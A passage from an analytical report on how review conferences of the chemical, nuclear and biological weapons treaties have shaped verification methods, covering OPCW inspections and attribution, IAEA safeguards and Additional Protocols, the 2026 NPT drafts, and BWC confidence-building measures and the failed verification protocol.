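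By 2022 the method had a more basic problem, because the three pools sort only uninspected plants and most countries would soon have none left. Three quarters of the states with inspectable plants had few or no uninspected ones, and the Secretariat expected that within a few years only four or five states would still have a large number.

| Date | Change | Who decided | Part played by a review conference |
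|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | First relevance score | Secretariat | None; the first conference was in 2003 |
| May 2007 | New interim selection method | Director-General | The 2003 conference had asked the Council for recommendations |
| September 2011 | Three pools and new product weights | Director-General, after consultations in the Council | His note cites the 2008 text |
| October 2011 | Guidelines on geographical spread | Executive Council | None evident |
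| 2019 | Fewer early repeat visits | Apparently the Secretariat | None evident |

The April 2013 conference, which is not in the table, met fifteen months after the revised method took effect. It adopted a final document by consensus but did not produce the definitive method the treaty calls for. The method was still interim in March 2023, two months before the fifth review conference. By then, the "early agreement" the parties had sought on states' proposals was almost twenty years overdue.

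Twenty years of requests therefore had uneven results. The Secretariat improved the parts of the procedure it controlled, sometimes with encouragement from a review conference. The part that needed agreement among governments hardly changed. Asking the Council to find that agreement did not help much, because the Council is made up of representatives of the same governments.

#### What happened to the 2023 text

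The fifth review conference, in May 2023, would have been a natural place to reconsider all this. Delegations nearly agreed on text about industry verification, but the conference adopted no final document, so that text lapsed along with the parts on which delegations were far apart. The Council could have adopted the industry text as a separate decision, since the convention does not require such decisions to be made at a review conference.

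The main proposals of 2023 do not seem to have gone through. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, made for Britain in November 2026, called the 2028 review conference an opportunity for "substantial reform" of the verification regime, which suggests that those proposals had not yet been adopted. According to OPCW (2025), the Council still had an agenda item on follow-up to the review conferences in July 2025, although no review conference had agreed on anything to follow up since 2013.

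#### The number of inspections

The 2003 conference had also wanted more inspections at these plants, "to the extent found appropriate as the budget process unfolds". This left the decision with the annual Conference, which sets the number through the OPCW's budget. Inspectors had made 97 visits in the nearly three years up to the end of 2002, but the number rose, and the 2011 budget alone covered 127. The Secretariat planned 169 for 2020 and 162 for 2021, but only 110 for 2022.

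More recent figures combine these plants with those that handle scheduled chemicals. The Conference adopted a budget for 2026 and 2027 on 25 November 2025 (OPCW, 2025). By March 2026, Britain's ambassador supported a return to 241 industry inspections a year (Rampling, in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). The Council decided on a revised draft budget for 2027 on 7 October 2026, according to the catalogue in the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*. In its November statement, Britain welcomed the return to 241 inspections as part of that revision.

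Inspections that have been budgeted for may still not happen if member states pay late. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that member states had not paid about 20 million euros of their 2026 contributions, roughly a quarter of the budget, and that the Director-General asked every division of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December. Late payment can affect the number of plants visited in a given year more than any statement from a review conference.

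### Naming the users of chemical weapons

At the special session of June 2018, states gave the OPCW the task of identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria, the largest recent change to its work. The states behind the decision did not wait for the fourth review conference, which was only five months away.

They had reason to hurry because no international body was naming those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and reports of attacks continued. A joint panel of the United Nations and the OPCW had done this work until its mandate ran out in November 2017, after Russia vetoed an extension in the Security Council. The poisonings in Salisbury in March 2018 added to the pressure.

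The decision was also much more specific about timing than the requests of 2003. Paragraph 24 of the decision, as quoted in the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026), gave the Director-General 30 days to send a report on initial implementation to all parties and to the United Nations Secretary-General. The Secretariat set up its Investigation and Identification Team, whose first findings, published in April 2020, attributed three attacks in Syria in March 2017 to the Syrian air force. The Council was still receiving progress reports on the decision in October 2026.

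No review conference prompted any of this. If anything, the special session influenced the review conference that November, where, according to CBW Events, the main division was over attribution, the subject of the special session's vote. The vote gave the inspectors a new task within months, but the losing side continued the dispute at the next meeting.

The argument about who should name users of chemical weapons has since moved beyond Syria. In its November 2026 statement, Britain endorsed a Ukrainian national report that Russian forces were using riot control agents on the battlefield, and asked other parties to support having the OPCW independently identify those responsible.

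### Adding nerve agents to the schedules

At the 2003 review conference, the parties asked the Council to consider whether any new chemicals belonged on the schedules, but set no deadline. They made no changes themselves, in line with the Scientific Advisory Board's advice at the time.

Novichok-type agents, the family of nerve agents used in Salisbury, were added to Schedule 1 sixteen years later in response to that attack. The convention already banned their use as weapons, since its definition covers any toxic chemical that a state does not hold for a permitted purpose. The listing made them subject to the Schedule 1 duties on declarations and inspections.

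The first proposal arrived about five weeks before the fourth review conference. The simplified procedure for changing an annex runs on its own timetable, so it made no difference that the review conference ended without an agreed text. The 600 days from that proposal to entry into force break down as follows:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the first proposal to adoption by the Conference | 407 |
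| From adoption to the Director-General's notification | 13 |
| From notification to entry into force | 180 |
| **Total** | **600** |

If nobody had objected in April 2019, the changes could have taken effect within about 360 days of the proposal. The objections and the wait for the November session delayed them by about eight months, but they still took effect almost three years before the next review conference opened.

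This can fairly be counted as a success for the standing procedures, but they start only when a state makes a proposal, and no state proposed these chemicals until after an attack with one of them. The 2003 request was meant to make the Council look for such gaps in advance, but it did not have that effect.

### Laboratories for biological toxins

The most recent change concerns techniques, in particular the designated laboratories that analyse samples for the OPCW. The Conference set the conditions for designating them at its first session, in May 1997. In May 2000 it told the Council to decide on guidelines for designation, and the Council did so the next month, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). The organisation had its basic rules for laboratories three years before the first review conference.

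Toxins made by living organisms do not fit easily into that system. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, is listed in Schedule 1 but is a protein far larger than a typical nerve agent molecule. A laboratory that is good at identifying sarin may need other methods and equipment to identify ricin. If investigators suspected a ricin attack, they would want laboratories that had already shown they could identify it.

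To prepare for this, the Secretariat organised seven exercises on analysing biological toxins and one trial proficiency test between 2016 and 2024. In a proficiency test, laboratories have to identify what is in the samples they receive. A second trial, on ricin, ran from August 2025 to March 2026. According to OPCW (2026), laboratories took part voluntarily, and the trial was a step towards an official test. The trial did not replace the tests that laboratories must pass to gain or keep the existing designation.

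In October 2026 the Secretariat put a draft decision to the Executive Council to establish a network of laboratories for this work. Britain supported it in an FCDO statement to that session, arguing that the network would allow the OPCW to help identify a toxin quickly and trace who had used it. Britain had a particular interest in the subject because it holds that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was highly likely killed with the toxin epibatidine in 2024.

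The Council unanimously supported the proposal, and Britain welcomed that support when the Conference met in the week of 23 November 2026. The public statements from the opening do not make clear whether the Conference also had to approve the network, or whether it did so that week. If the network goes ahead, laboratories will still have to prove their competence before investigators can rely on them.

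The next review conference was two years away, and no one seems to have suggested waiting for it. No earlier conference appears to have prompted the work either. The exercises began three years after the 2013 conference, and the 2018 and 2023 conferences adopted no text in which they could have requested the network. The Secretariat gathered evidence through successive trials and then took a specific proposal to a body that could act on it.

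## Endorsing methods decided elsewhere: the nuclear non-proliferation conferences

Since 1975 the parties to the NPT have often used their review conferences to praise a method the IAEA had already adopted, or to urge states to accept one. The parties cannot instruct the agency's inspectors, but their diplomats argue for weeks over the wording, presumably because they expect it to have some effect. An endorsement might lead the agency to develop a new method, or make states quicker to accept one. It might also only record what the agency and its members have already done.

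### Who decides how safeguards work

The safeguards agreements that Article III requires follow a standard text. In 1970 the agency's Board of Governors set up a committee open to all member states, and the committee wrote the text within a year. Agreements based on it cover all of a state's nuclear material in peaceful use and are called comprehensive safeguards agreements. More detailed "subsidiary arrangements" specify when and how each state must report, and the IAEA's Secretariat writes its own criteria for planning inspections.

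Those criteria contain some of the numbers that matter most to an inspector. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. For uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg. If a state diverts either material in unirradiated form, the agency aims to detect the diversion within about a month. The NPT contains none of these figures, and no review conference set them.

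Delegations accept this division of work even when they want new rules. In 2026 China was worried about nuclear-weapon states supplying weapons-grade uranium to others for submarine reactors. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Main Committee II* (2026), China wanted governments to develop the safeguards for such transfers by consensus within the IAEA, and did not ask the review conference to write them.

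### The two sequences of decisions

| Date | NPT review conference | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| May 1975 | Final declaration, section on Article III: more support for improving techniques, instruments and data handling | |
| 1983 | | Finishes work with six governments and Euratom on how to inspect centrifuge enrichment plants |
| September 1985 | Final declaration, section on Article III: welcomes the centrifuge method and wants new instruments in use sooner | |
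| September 1990 | Discusses special inspections; no final declaration | |
| February 1992 | | Board confirms the right to special inspections and asks for design information earlier |
| May 1995 | Decision 2, paragraphs 9 and 11: the IAEA is the competent authority, and should become better at detecting undeclared activities | |
| June 1995 | | Board backs new measures that need no extra legal authority |
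| May 1997 | | Board approves the model Additional Protocol |
| May 2000 | Final document, section on Article III: the protocol's measures are becoming part of the safeguards system | |
| 2002 | | Completes a framework for combining the old and new measures |
| May 2010 | Action 28 encourages states to conclude Additional Protocols; Action 32 supports IAEA decisions to strengthen safeguards | |
| 2013–2014 | | Secretariat explains state-level planning in two reports; Board takes note |

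The conferences of 1980 and 2005, which are not in the table, also ended without an agreed text on substance.

The 1985 entry is the clearest case of a conference endorsing finished work. Centrifuge plants were hard to inspect because their operators wanted to keep the machines secret, while inspectors needed to know that nobody was using them to make weapons-grade uranium. The governments that owned the technology and the two inspectorates agreed to let inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, a limited number of times a year. Two years later the NPT's parties welcomed the method, which they had not designed and which did not depend on their approval.

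In 1975, by contrast, the parties looked ahead and asked for better instruments. But they set no deadline and specified no particular instrument, so almost any later improvement would seem to fulfil the request.

State-level planning is the most recent major change. The agency used to plan inspections mainly by type of plant and amount of material. Now its analysts consider a country as a whole, work out how it could obtain material for a weapon, and decide which steps in that process to watch most closely. Russia and some other states feared that this would let the agency treat similar countries differently. They asked for an explanation at the IAEA, which answered with the reports of 2013 and 2014. The NPT's parties have not adopted a final document since, so the agency has introduced this method without their agreed endorsement.

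### Special inspections: did a conference cause the change?

A special inspection is one outside the routine schedule. Under the standard agreement, the agency may ask for one if what it has learned from a state, including through routine inspections, is not enough to meet its responsibilities. It has to consult the state first. If the state refuses and the matter is urgent, the Board can call on the state to comply. The agency had the right to ask for special inspections for almost twenty years without using it to search for undeclared nuclear sites.

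Delegates at the 1990 review conference discussed whether the IAEA should make more use of its right to carry out special inspections. The effectiveness of IAEA safeguards was a prominent subject, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, but disputes over disarmament prevented a final declaration. Seventeen months later, in February 1992, the IAEA's Board confirmed that the agency could carry out these inspections where necessary to make sure that all of a state's peaceful nuclear material was under safeguards.

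The conference came before the decision and could have caused it, but a discovery in 1991, between the two meetings, gave the Board a far stronger reason to act than a discussion that had produced no agreed text. Inspectors working under a Security Council resolution found that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraq was an NPT party with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and some of the work had gone on at a site the agency visited regularly.

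The 1990 discussion still shows that governments already knew of the neglected right when they learned about Iraq's programme, so they did not have to invent a remedy during the crisis. Many of the same governments sit on the Board, and their diplomats may well have taken the idea from one meeting to the other. The dates alone are not enough to establish that they did. That would require Board members citing the review conference when they explained their positions, or officials recalling that it had changed their instructions.

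The Board confirmed an existing right in 1992, but its confirmation could not guarantee access. A year later the agency asked to visit two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

In February 1992 the Board also asked states to supply design information as soon as they decided to build a new plant. This information consists of drawings and descriptions of the plant, which inspectors use to plan their checks. States had been able to wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when a plant might be nearly finished. Each state had to accept the change in its subsidiary arrangements. Iran did so only in 2003, and in 2007 it announced that it was returning to the old rule. Like the Board's other decision that month, this one followed events in Iraq, and only its date connects it with the 1990 conference.

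There is better evidence that the 1995 conference influenced the agency, apparently by giving it a deadline. In 1993 the Secretariat began a programme to strengthen safeguards and called it "93+2", because it meant to have proposals ready in two years, in time for the conference that would decide whether to extend the NPT. In May 1995 the parties said that the IAEA should become better at detecting undeclared activities. In June the Board backed the first set of measures, including wider use of swabs to detect traces of nuclear material. The conference's text did not produce those measures, because the Secretariat could not have developed them in the few weeks between the two meetings.

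### Additional Protocols: did endorsement speed them up?

The second set of measures needed new legal authority and became the model Additional Protocol of May 1997. A state with a protocol must declare much more than its nuclear material. For example, it reports on uranium mines, nuclear fuel research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to visit such places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can take environmental samples. The Board approved the model, but each state decides whether to conclude a protocol.

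That makes uptake a fair test of endorsement, because the NPT's parties were addressing the very states that had to decide. In Action 28 of their 2010 plan they encouraged every party without a protocol to bring one into force "as soon as possible" and to apply it provisionally in the meantime. The approximate numbers of protocols in force were as follows:

| End of year | In force | Average gain per year since the previous row |
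|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 62 | |
| 2009 | 94 | 6 |
| 2010 | 104 | 10 |
| 2011 | 114 | 10 |
| 2015 | 127 | 3 |

The pace rose by more than half in 2010 and 2011, but this is weak evidence that the endorsement worked. Around seven of the ten protocols that took effect in 2010 did so before the conference adopted its final document on 28 May. Governments may have hurried to finish in time for the conference, which would be another case of a date influencing governments more than a text did. The ten protocols that took effect in 2011 are better evidence for an effect, but many of those states had started the process before the conference. By May 2010 the Board had approved protocols for about 30 states that had yet to bring them into force.

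Some states also had reasons for adopting protocols that were unrelated to the New York conferences. The United Arab Emirates brought its protocol into force in December 2010, and its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States had made one a condition of American exports. National or regional politics can affect the count even more. On 30 April 2004, protocols took effect for all fifteen members of the European Union at once, because they had arranged to finish together. They had signed in 1998, before any review conference had commented on the model, though someone who looked only at the totals might attribute the jump to the 2000 endorsement.

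The increase later slowed. In May 2026 Japan told the committee on safeguards that 140 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, according to the United Nations transcript. The comparable figure at the end of 2015 was about 121, so the gain since then has averaged less than two a year. This is partly because some of the states still without a protocol object to it. Brazil joined the consensus on Action 28 in 2010 but has long declined to conclude a protocol, and in 2026 it proposed deleting the paragraph that repeated the action.

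So the endorsement may have led some governments that already meant to accept a protocol to do so sooner, but it had no visible effect on those that did not. The figures are inconclusive, because nobody knows how many protocols would have taken effect if the 2010 conference had failed. The remaining states are also likely to be more reluctant, so a falling rate does not prove that encouragement was useless.

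### Recording a method, and what states do with the record

Most of the table fits the third claim, that conferences only recorded what others had decided. In 2000 the parties described the protocol three years after the Board had approved it. In 2010 they supported decisions by "IAEA policy bodies" in general, which did not commit them in advance to any particular decision.

But once the parties have agreed on a sentence, they keep using it in later negotiations. In 2026 the Arab Group, represented by Egypt, repeatedly asked the committee to return to wording from 2010, and Brazil did the same. Japan defended two paragraphs on Additional Protocols as consistent with both the 2010 document and the unadopted 2022 draft. An old endorsement makes it harder to change what later documents say about a method. States can accuse anyone who tries to weaken the wording of going back on a commitment,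 and a cautious delegation can resist stronger wording by insisting on the original.

States disagree over whether the verification "standard" includes an Additional Protocol. A working paper published by Japan's Foreign Ministry calls a comprehensive agreement together with a protocol "the current verification standard" under Article III. The paper argues that the agency needs both to conclude that all of a country's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. If that standard applies to everyone, a state without a protocol falls short. States such as Brazil reject this implication because the treaty requires them to have a safeguards agreement, while a protocol is voluntary.

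Viet, the president of the 2026 conference, began with a compromise. The first draft described the two instruments together as "the enhanced verification standard for that State", meaning a state that already had both. This praised the protocol without holding countries to it if they had not accepted it.

### The safeguards text of 2026

Viet issued five versions of the final document in just over two weeks. He circulated the first, the zero draft, unusually early, on 6 May. The 2022 conference had no such draft until its last week (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*). This gave the committees time to work on the wording, but they responded with a large number of amendments, and each committee eventually adopted a purely procedural report.

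Most states welcomed what the zero draft said about the IAEA, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Much of it was familiar, and the paragraph encouraging states to conclude Additional Protocols repeated Action 28 from 2010 almost word for word.

One sentence in the draft came closest to addressing whether verification methods were keeping up with technology. According to *NPT 2026 DRAFT OUTCOME DOCUMENT* (2026), an unverified comparison of the drafts posted online, paragraph 16 said that IAEA safeguards should be assessed regularly, "including in light of technological developments". The parties had called for regular assessment before, but the reference to technology was new. The sentence would have placed no duty on the agency, which already updates its equipment. Brazil told the committee that the paragraph was unclear,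 and both Brazil and the Arab Group wanted the 2010 wording instead. The sentence appears to be missing from the next version.

The text on Additional Protocols changed more gradually:

| Version | Additional Protocol | Other safeguards text |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 6 May | A "sovereign decision"; with a safeguards agreement, the "enhanced verification standard" for that state; parties without one encouraged to conclude it | Regular assessment in light of technology; concern at the Board's finding that Iran was in non-compliance |
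| Rev.1, 13 May | Now a "voluntary, sovereign decision" | Sentence on technology apparently gone; nobody should undermine the IAEA's authority; general concern about non-compliance |
| Rev.2, 17 May | Encouragement now opens with the voluntary nature of protocols and ends "in conformity with their national legislation" | States should take concerns about non-compliance to the IAEA |
| Rev.3, 21 May | "Enhanced verification standard" gone, along with the phrase on national legislation | Sentence on undermining the IAEA gone; new line that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons |
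| Rev.4, 22 May | As in Rev.3 | As in Rev.3, with the paragraph naming Iran still in brackets |

Brazil and the Arab Group had both asked for more emphasis on the voluntary nature of protocols, and the text had it by Rev.1. The phrase about an enhanced standard was still in Rev.2, according to a second comparison in the same series, but disappeared when Viet shortened the whole document. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, counts 93 operative paragraphs in Rev.2 and 45 in Rev.3. Viet may have cut the phrase for length, because it was contentious, or for both reasons.

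soldierofthepen (2026), in *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, a blog post that reproduces the paragraphs side by side, regrets the loss. The blogger thinks that even the original wording was too weak, since a safeguards agreement plus a protocol should be the standard for every party without nuclear weapons. On the substance this is a reasonable position. An inspectorate that sees only declared material is badly placed to find a secret plant, as Iraq had shown. But all five versions left the decision to each state, so keeping the phrase would not have given inspectors access to a single new site.

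Rev.4 still described the model protocol as important for strengthening safeguards, encouraged states to conclude protocols based on it, and called on all parties to ensure the IAEA had the political, technical and financial support it needed. A diplomat arguing in Vienna for a larger safeguards budget might have found those lines useful, but the governments there would have had to approve the money.

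The United States argued in the committee that safeguards under Article III do not fully verify that states are keeping their promise in Article II not to manufacture nuclear weapons, because a state can do much of the preparation before it assembles one. Its delegate said verification "must adapt to keep pace" with the problem, but added that the United States was not proposing any specific measures. A review conference is a natural place to point out such a gap, though closing it would take action elsewhere.

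### Safeguards after the failed conference

The conference ended on 22 May without a final document, chiefly because of the dispute over naming Iran. There is no sign that this changed any IAEA practice, and the agency's agreements with states remained in force. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said at her closing press conference that the treaty's legal obligations also remained. She nevertheless urged the parties to take three failures in a row very seriously.

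Iran was already restricting inspections before the conference opened. A final document could have called on Iran to cooperate, as the Board had done, but could not have forced it to let inspectors in.

In the years after the 2022 conference, which also failed, states were evidently still prepared to accept more verification without a new endorsement from a review conference. According to the 2026 drafts, as reproduced in the online comparison, six more parties concluded comprehensive safeguards agreements between the 2022 and 2026 conferences, leaving only one that had not. Japan also told the committee that Somalia and Guinea had recently brought Additional Protocols into force.

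Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, calls the argument that the technical work goes on regardless "self-soothing", because a treaty also depends on its political authority and on its members' willingness to keep investing in it. If he is right, the damage would appear slowly, perhaps with parliaments putting off Additional Protocols or governments resisting the agency's budget. A few months is too short a time to judge that. The figures on protocols show a marked slowdown over the past fifteen years, but it began by 2013, before the first of the three failed conferences, in 2015.

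## Creating measures without an inspectorate: the biological weapons conferences

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have no Executive Council or Board of Governors that they can ask for a better way of checking compliance. Since 1986 they have used their review conferences to create measures themselves. The only lasting one is the yearly information returns. They have also made several attempts at verification, but none has yet given inspectors the right to enter a laboratory.

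The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have little institutional support between review conferences. The BWC Implementation Support Unit had three staff until the 2022 conference added a fourth, and every review conference since 2006 has had to renew its mandate, according to the unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The parties meet for three days a year, mainly to manage the budget and the programme of work. In December 2025 a procedural dispute with Russia took over that meeting, and CBW Events (2025) reported that Côte d'Ivoire and the African group expressed disappointment that it had become entirely procedural.

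| Review conference | Result for checking compliance |
|---|---|
| Second, 1986 | Created the yearly returns |
| Third, 1991 | Expanded the returns; set up a group of experts on verification |
| Fourth, 1996 | Encouraged the negotiators of a protocol to finish before the next conference |
| Fifth, 2001–02 | Suspended for a year; agreed on annual meetings, without verification on the agenda |
| Sixth, 2006 | Created the support unit; allowed electronic returns |
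| Seventh, 2011 | Made small changes to the forms |
| Eighth, 2016 | Renewed the support unit; left the programme of work to the 2017 annual meeting |
| Ninth, 2022 | Set up a working group whose topics include verification |

### The yearly returns

By 1986 the parties had good reason to want more information about each other. The United States had accused the Soviet Union of causing a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk through an accident at a military laboratory, and the convention had no routine way to settle the matter. At the second review conference, in 1986, the parties agreed to exchange information every year on high-containment laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, the publication of research, and contacts between scientists. A meeting of experts worked out the details in the spring of 1987. The exchange began that year because the agreement was a political commitment and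 needed no ratification.

The third conference, in 1991, doubled the number of subjects to eight by adding national programmes of defence against biological weapons, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. In 2011 the seventh conference removed the form on contacts between scientists and trimmed or clarified some others, leaving six forms.

| Form | What a state reports |
|---|---|
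| A | High-containment laboratories, and its biological defence programme |
| B | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern |
| C | How it encourages the publication and use of research |
| E | Laws and regulations that implement the convention |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes, going back to 1946 |
| G | Plants that make vaccines for people |

The parties could have revised these forms every five years, but they have done so far less often. Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, told delegates in August 2025 that the forms had last changed in 2011, and only in minor ways, according to an automatic transcript from the UN (2025). In his view, the present system essentially dates from 1991. For example, a government that makes veterinary vaccines in large fermenters still has no form for reporting them. The parties discussed the returns in 2012 and 2013, and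 again from 2018 to 2020, but did not change any of the forms.

#### Who takes part

For more than thirty years, fewer than half the parties sent in a return in any year. Participation has since risen, and in 2024 the support unit received a record 113 returns, from about 60 per cent of the 187 parties. It had received 108 by 12 September 2025 and expected that year's total to set a new record. The number of parties that had never submitted a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025.

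Training probably helped, since the unit held 55 events between 2022 and August 2025. It also introduced a better online platform in 2024, funded by voluntary contributions. Neither step required a new decision about the content of the returns. A small staff can evidently improve participation between conferences, within a system that a conference has created.

Few people seem to read the returns, however. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit polled about 60 of the national officials who prepare them. Twenty-nine per cent never looked at other countries' returns, 30 per cent hardly did, and 7 per cent did regularly. The respondents were volunteers at one event, so the figures are only a rough guide, but these officials should be among the most interested readers. States had restricted about 65 per cent of the 2025 returns to other parties, so the public cannot read those.

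#### Why they are not verification

Feakes reminded delegates that the returns are not declarations, do not replace verification and were not designed to assess compliance. Each state decides what to report, and the support unit has no mandate to judge whether what the state reports is true. Measured against the four levels of a verification method, the parties have a reporting procedure but no legal right of access, inspection techniques or common evaluation of findings.

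The Soviet Union submitted returns from 1987 without disclosing that it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Form F, added in the 1991 expansion, gave Russia a place to acknowledge in 1992 that offensive work had continued into that year. But the admission followed a change of government in Moscow, and Western governments thought it incomplete.

A government with other sources can still use the returns. It can ask about a laboratory it knows of that is missing from a return, and it may become less suspicious of one that appears every year with a plausible explanation. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a study based on interviews with 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations, describes the returns as a promising tool but finds that low participation, doubts about accuracy, restricted access and a lack of analysis have limited their value. In the unit's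 poll, 77 per cent of those who answered saw value in discussing the returns collectively. Such discussion would be a modest step towards evaluation and would not need an inspectorate.

### The experts and the 21 measures

In September 1991 the third review conference took up verification directly. The end of the Cold War had made intrusive inspection more acceptable, and negotiators in Geneva were finishing a chemical weapons treaty that would have its own inspectors. The United States doubted that anyone could verify a ban on biological weapons, so the conference set up a group of government experts rather than authorising negotiations. The group, soon known as VEREX, was to identify and examine possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint".

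The group met four times between March 1992 and September 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat. It settled on 21 measures. Some could be carried out at a distance, such as monitoring scientific publications, requiring declarations and watching sites by satellite. Others needed access to a site: interviewing staff, inspecting rooms and equipment, auditing records, taking samples, examining people medically or keeping instruments or inspectors there permanently.

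The experts assessed the amount and quality of information each measure would produce, whether it could distinguish banned activities from permitted ones, and whether it could resolve doubts about compliance. They also considered the equipment, staff and money each measure would require, its legal and safety implications, and its effect on research and commercial secrets.

The second of those tests is especially hard to pass in biology. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a defence laboratory may legitimately keep the agent an attacker would use. Because the convention's ban depends on purpose, an inspector who finds anthrax in a freezer has to judge why it is there. The inspector also cannot rely on large stocks as evidence, since a culture can grow from a small sample within days.

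The experts concluded that no measure would be enough by itself. A satellite image can show a building but not its purpose, and a sample can show which organism is present but not why someone is working on it. Combinations were more promising. For example, a declaration gives inspectors something to check, and an interview or an audit of purchases may reveal the purpose of work that a sample has detected. The group judged that some of the measures could strengthen the convention by increasing confidence that states were meeting their obligations.

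Governments later read this careful finding in different ways. The experts had agreed by consensus that the subject was technically worth pursuing, which left governments with a mainly political decision. But they had not claimed that any combination of measures would reliably expose a hidden programme, and they had not tested a complete inspection system in the field or worked out how often it would raise a false alarm.

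### From a special conference to a draft protocol

The parties could make that decision before the fourth review conference because they had agreed in 1991 that a majority of them could call a special conference to consider the experts' report. A majority did so, and the conference met in Geneva in September 1994, a year after the experts had finished.

The special conference created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to draft proposals that might go into a legally binding instrument. The group's mandate covered "possible verification measures", wording that states could accept even if they still doubted verification was feasible. The mandate also included definitions, stronger information returns, and peaceful cooperation under Article X of the convention, which developing countries saw as part of the bargain.

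The negotiations opened in January 1995, again under Tóth. For the first two years delegations mostly exchanged ideas, and they began work on a single rolling text only in July 1997. In March 2001 Tóth tried to resolve the many remaining disputes by issuing his own complete text of about 200 pages.

His draft protocol would have created an organisation with its own inspectorate. States would have had to declare defence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other facilities. Inspectors would have visited a random selection of declared sites to encourage accurate declarations. If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, states and the organisation could have sought clarification. A state that suspected a serious breach could have requested an investigation, including at an undeclared site. The protocol would have been a separate treaty, binding only the states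 that joined it.

#### The American case against it

The George W. Bush administration took office in January 2001 and reviewed the text that spring. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the text and that further changes would not solve the problem.

His first objection was that the protocol would not catch cheats. A country could do prohibited work at a small site it had never declared, or at a legitimate plant between visits. Inspectors would then find nothing wrong at the sites they visited. In the American view, such inspections would do little to deter a determined violator and might create false confidence.

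The second was the potential harm to honest states. The United States has a very large biotechnology industry and an extensive biological defence programme, so it expected to receive many visits. A company might lose a valuable strain or production process to a competitor if inspectors saw too much. Inspectors at a defence laboratory might learn which threats the country could not yet counter. The US government also feared that the provisions on cooperation would weaken the export controls it coordinated with its allies.

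#### The case for it

The European Union and other supporters argued that the protocol would make cheating harder and riskier, though they did not claim that inspectors would find every secret laboratory. A state would have to keep illegal work away from declared facilities or maintain a false account that could survive questions from visiting experts. Other governments would gain a procedure for acting on suspicions that they could otherwise only publicise or keep to themselves.

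Supporters responded to concerns about secrecy by pointing out that the draft let the host state control much of what visitors saw. Inspectors under the chemical convention already visited commercial plants, and drug companies were used to regulators examining their production lines. Several governments had held practice visits at biological facilities and reported that they could protect confidential information. A practice visit by friendly officials is an easier test than a real one, but it was better evidence than either side had in 1991.

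Both sides cited Iraq. From 1991, United Nations inspectors there had far wider powers than the protocol would have provided, yet Iraq did not admit to an offensive biological programme until July 1995. Sceptics took this as proof that a weaker system would fail. Supporters noted that the inspectors had made their case by tracing imports of tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria, and finding that Iraq's hospitals could not have needed so much. The inspectors had combined records, declarations and visits, much as the VEREX experts had suggested.

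The United States had good reason to say that the draft could not verify compliance in a strong sense. But its two main objections conflicted, because visits intrusive enough to expose a hidden programme would also have put more secrets at risk. No redraft could have met both objections in full, which may be why Washington rejected the whole approach. The supporters were defending a lower standard, closer to the one the experts had used in 1993. Governments had spent six years on the text without agreeing which standard it had to meet.

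China, Iran and other states also had reservations about Tóth's text, so the talks might have failed even with American support. Without that support they stopped, because the group worked by consensus and many governments saw little point in a protocol that left out the country with the largest biotechnology industry. The session ended in August without agreement even on a report.

### The suspended conference of 2001

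The fifth review conference opened on 19 November 2001, weeks after letters containing anthrax had killed four people in the United States. The American delegation accused Iraq, North Korea and several other states of pursuing biological weapons. It proposed that countries tighten their own laws, improve the security of dangerous agents and strengthen procedures for investigating suspicious outbreaks. Most of these measures depended on each government acting at home.

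Delegates had nonetheless agreed on much of a final declaration by the last day, 7 December. The United States then proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate and replacing the group with annual meetings. Its closest allies had not expected this and would not accept it. Tóth, now presiding over the review conference, suspended it for a year to prevent a complete failure.

When the parties reconvened in November 2002, they agreed on a programme of annual meetings for 2003 to 2005. Delegates would discuss subjects such as national legislation, laboratory security and codes of conduct for scientists. The programme did not include verification, and the conference adopted no final declaration.

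The parties never ended the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate, though the group has not met for a quarter of a century. When they created their present working group in 2022, they specified that it would not supersede that mandate, and drafters have repeated this assurance for the next group being planned. Some states evidently want to keep the option of returning to the old negotiations.

### The working group created in 2022

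Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the ninth review conference, has described its decision to put verification back on the agenda as the end of a 21-year deadlock. The conference did not choose any method. It created a working group open to all parties, with fifteen working days a year from 2023 to 2026, and gave it seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance;
- scientific and technological developments;
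- confidence-building and transparency;
- compliance and verification;
- national implementation;
- assistance, response and preparedness for an attack;
- organisation, institutions and finance.

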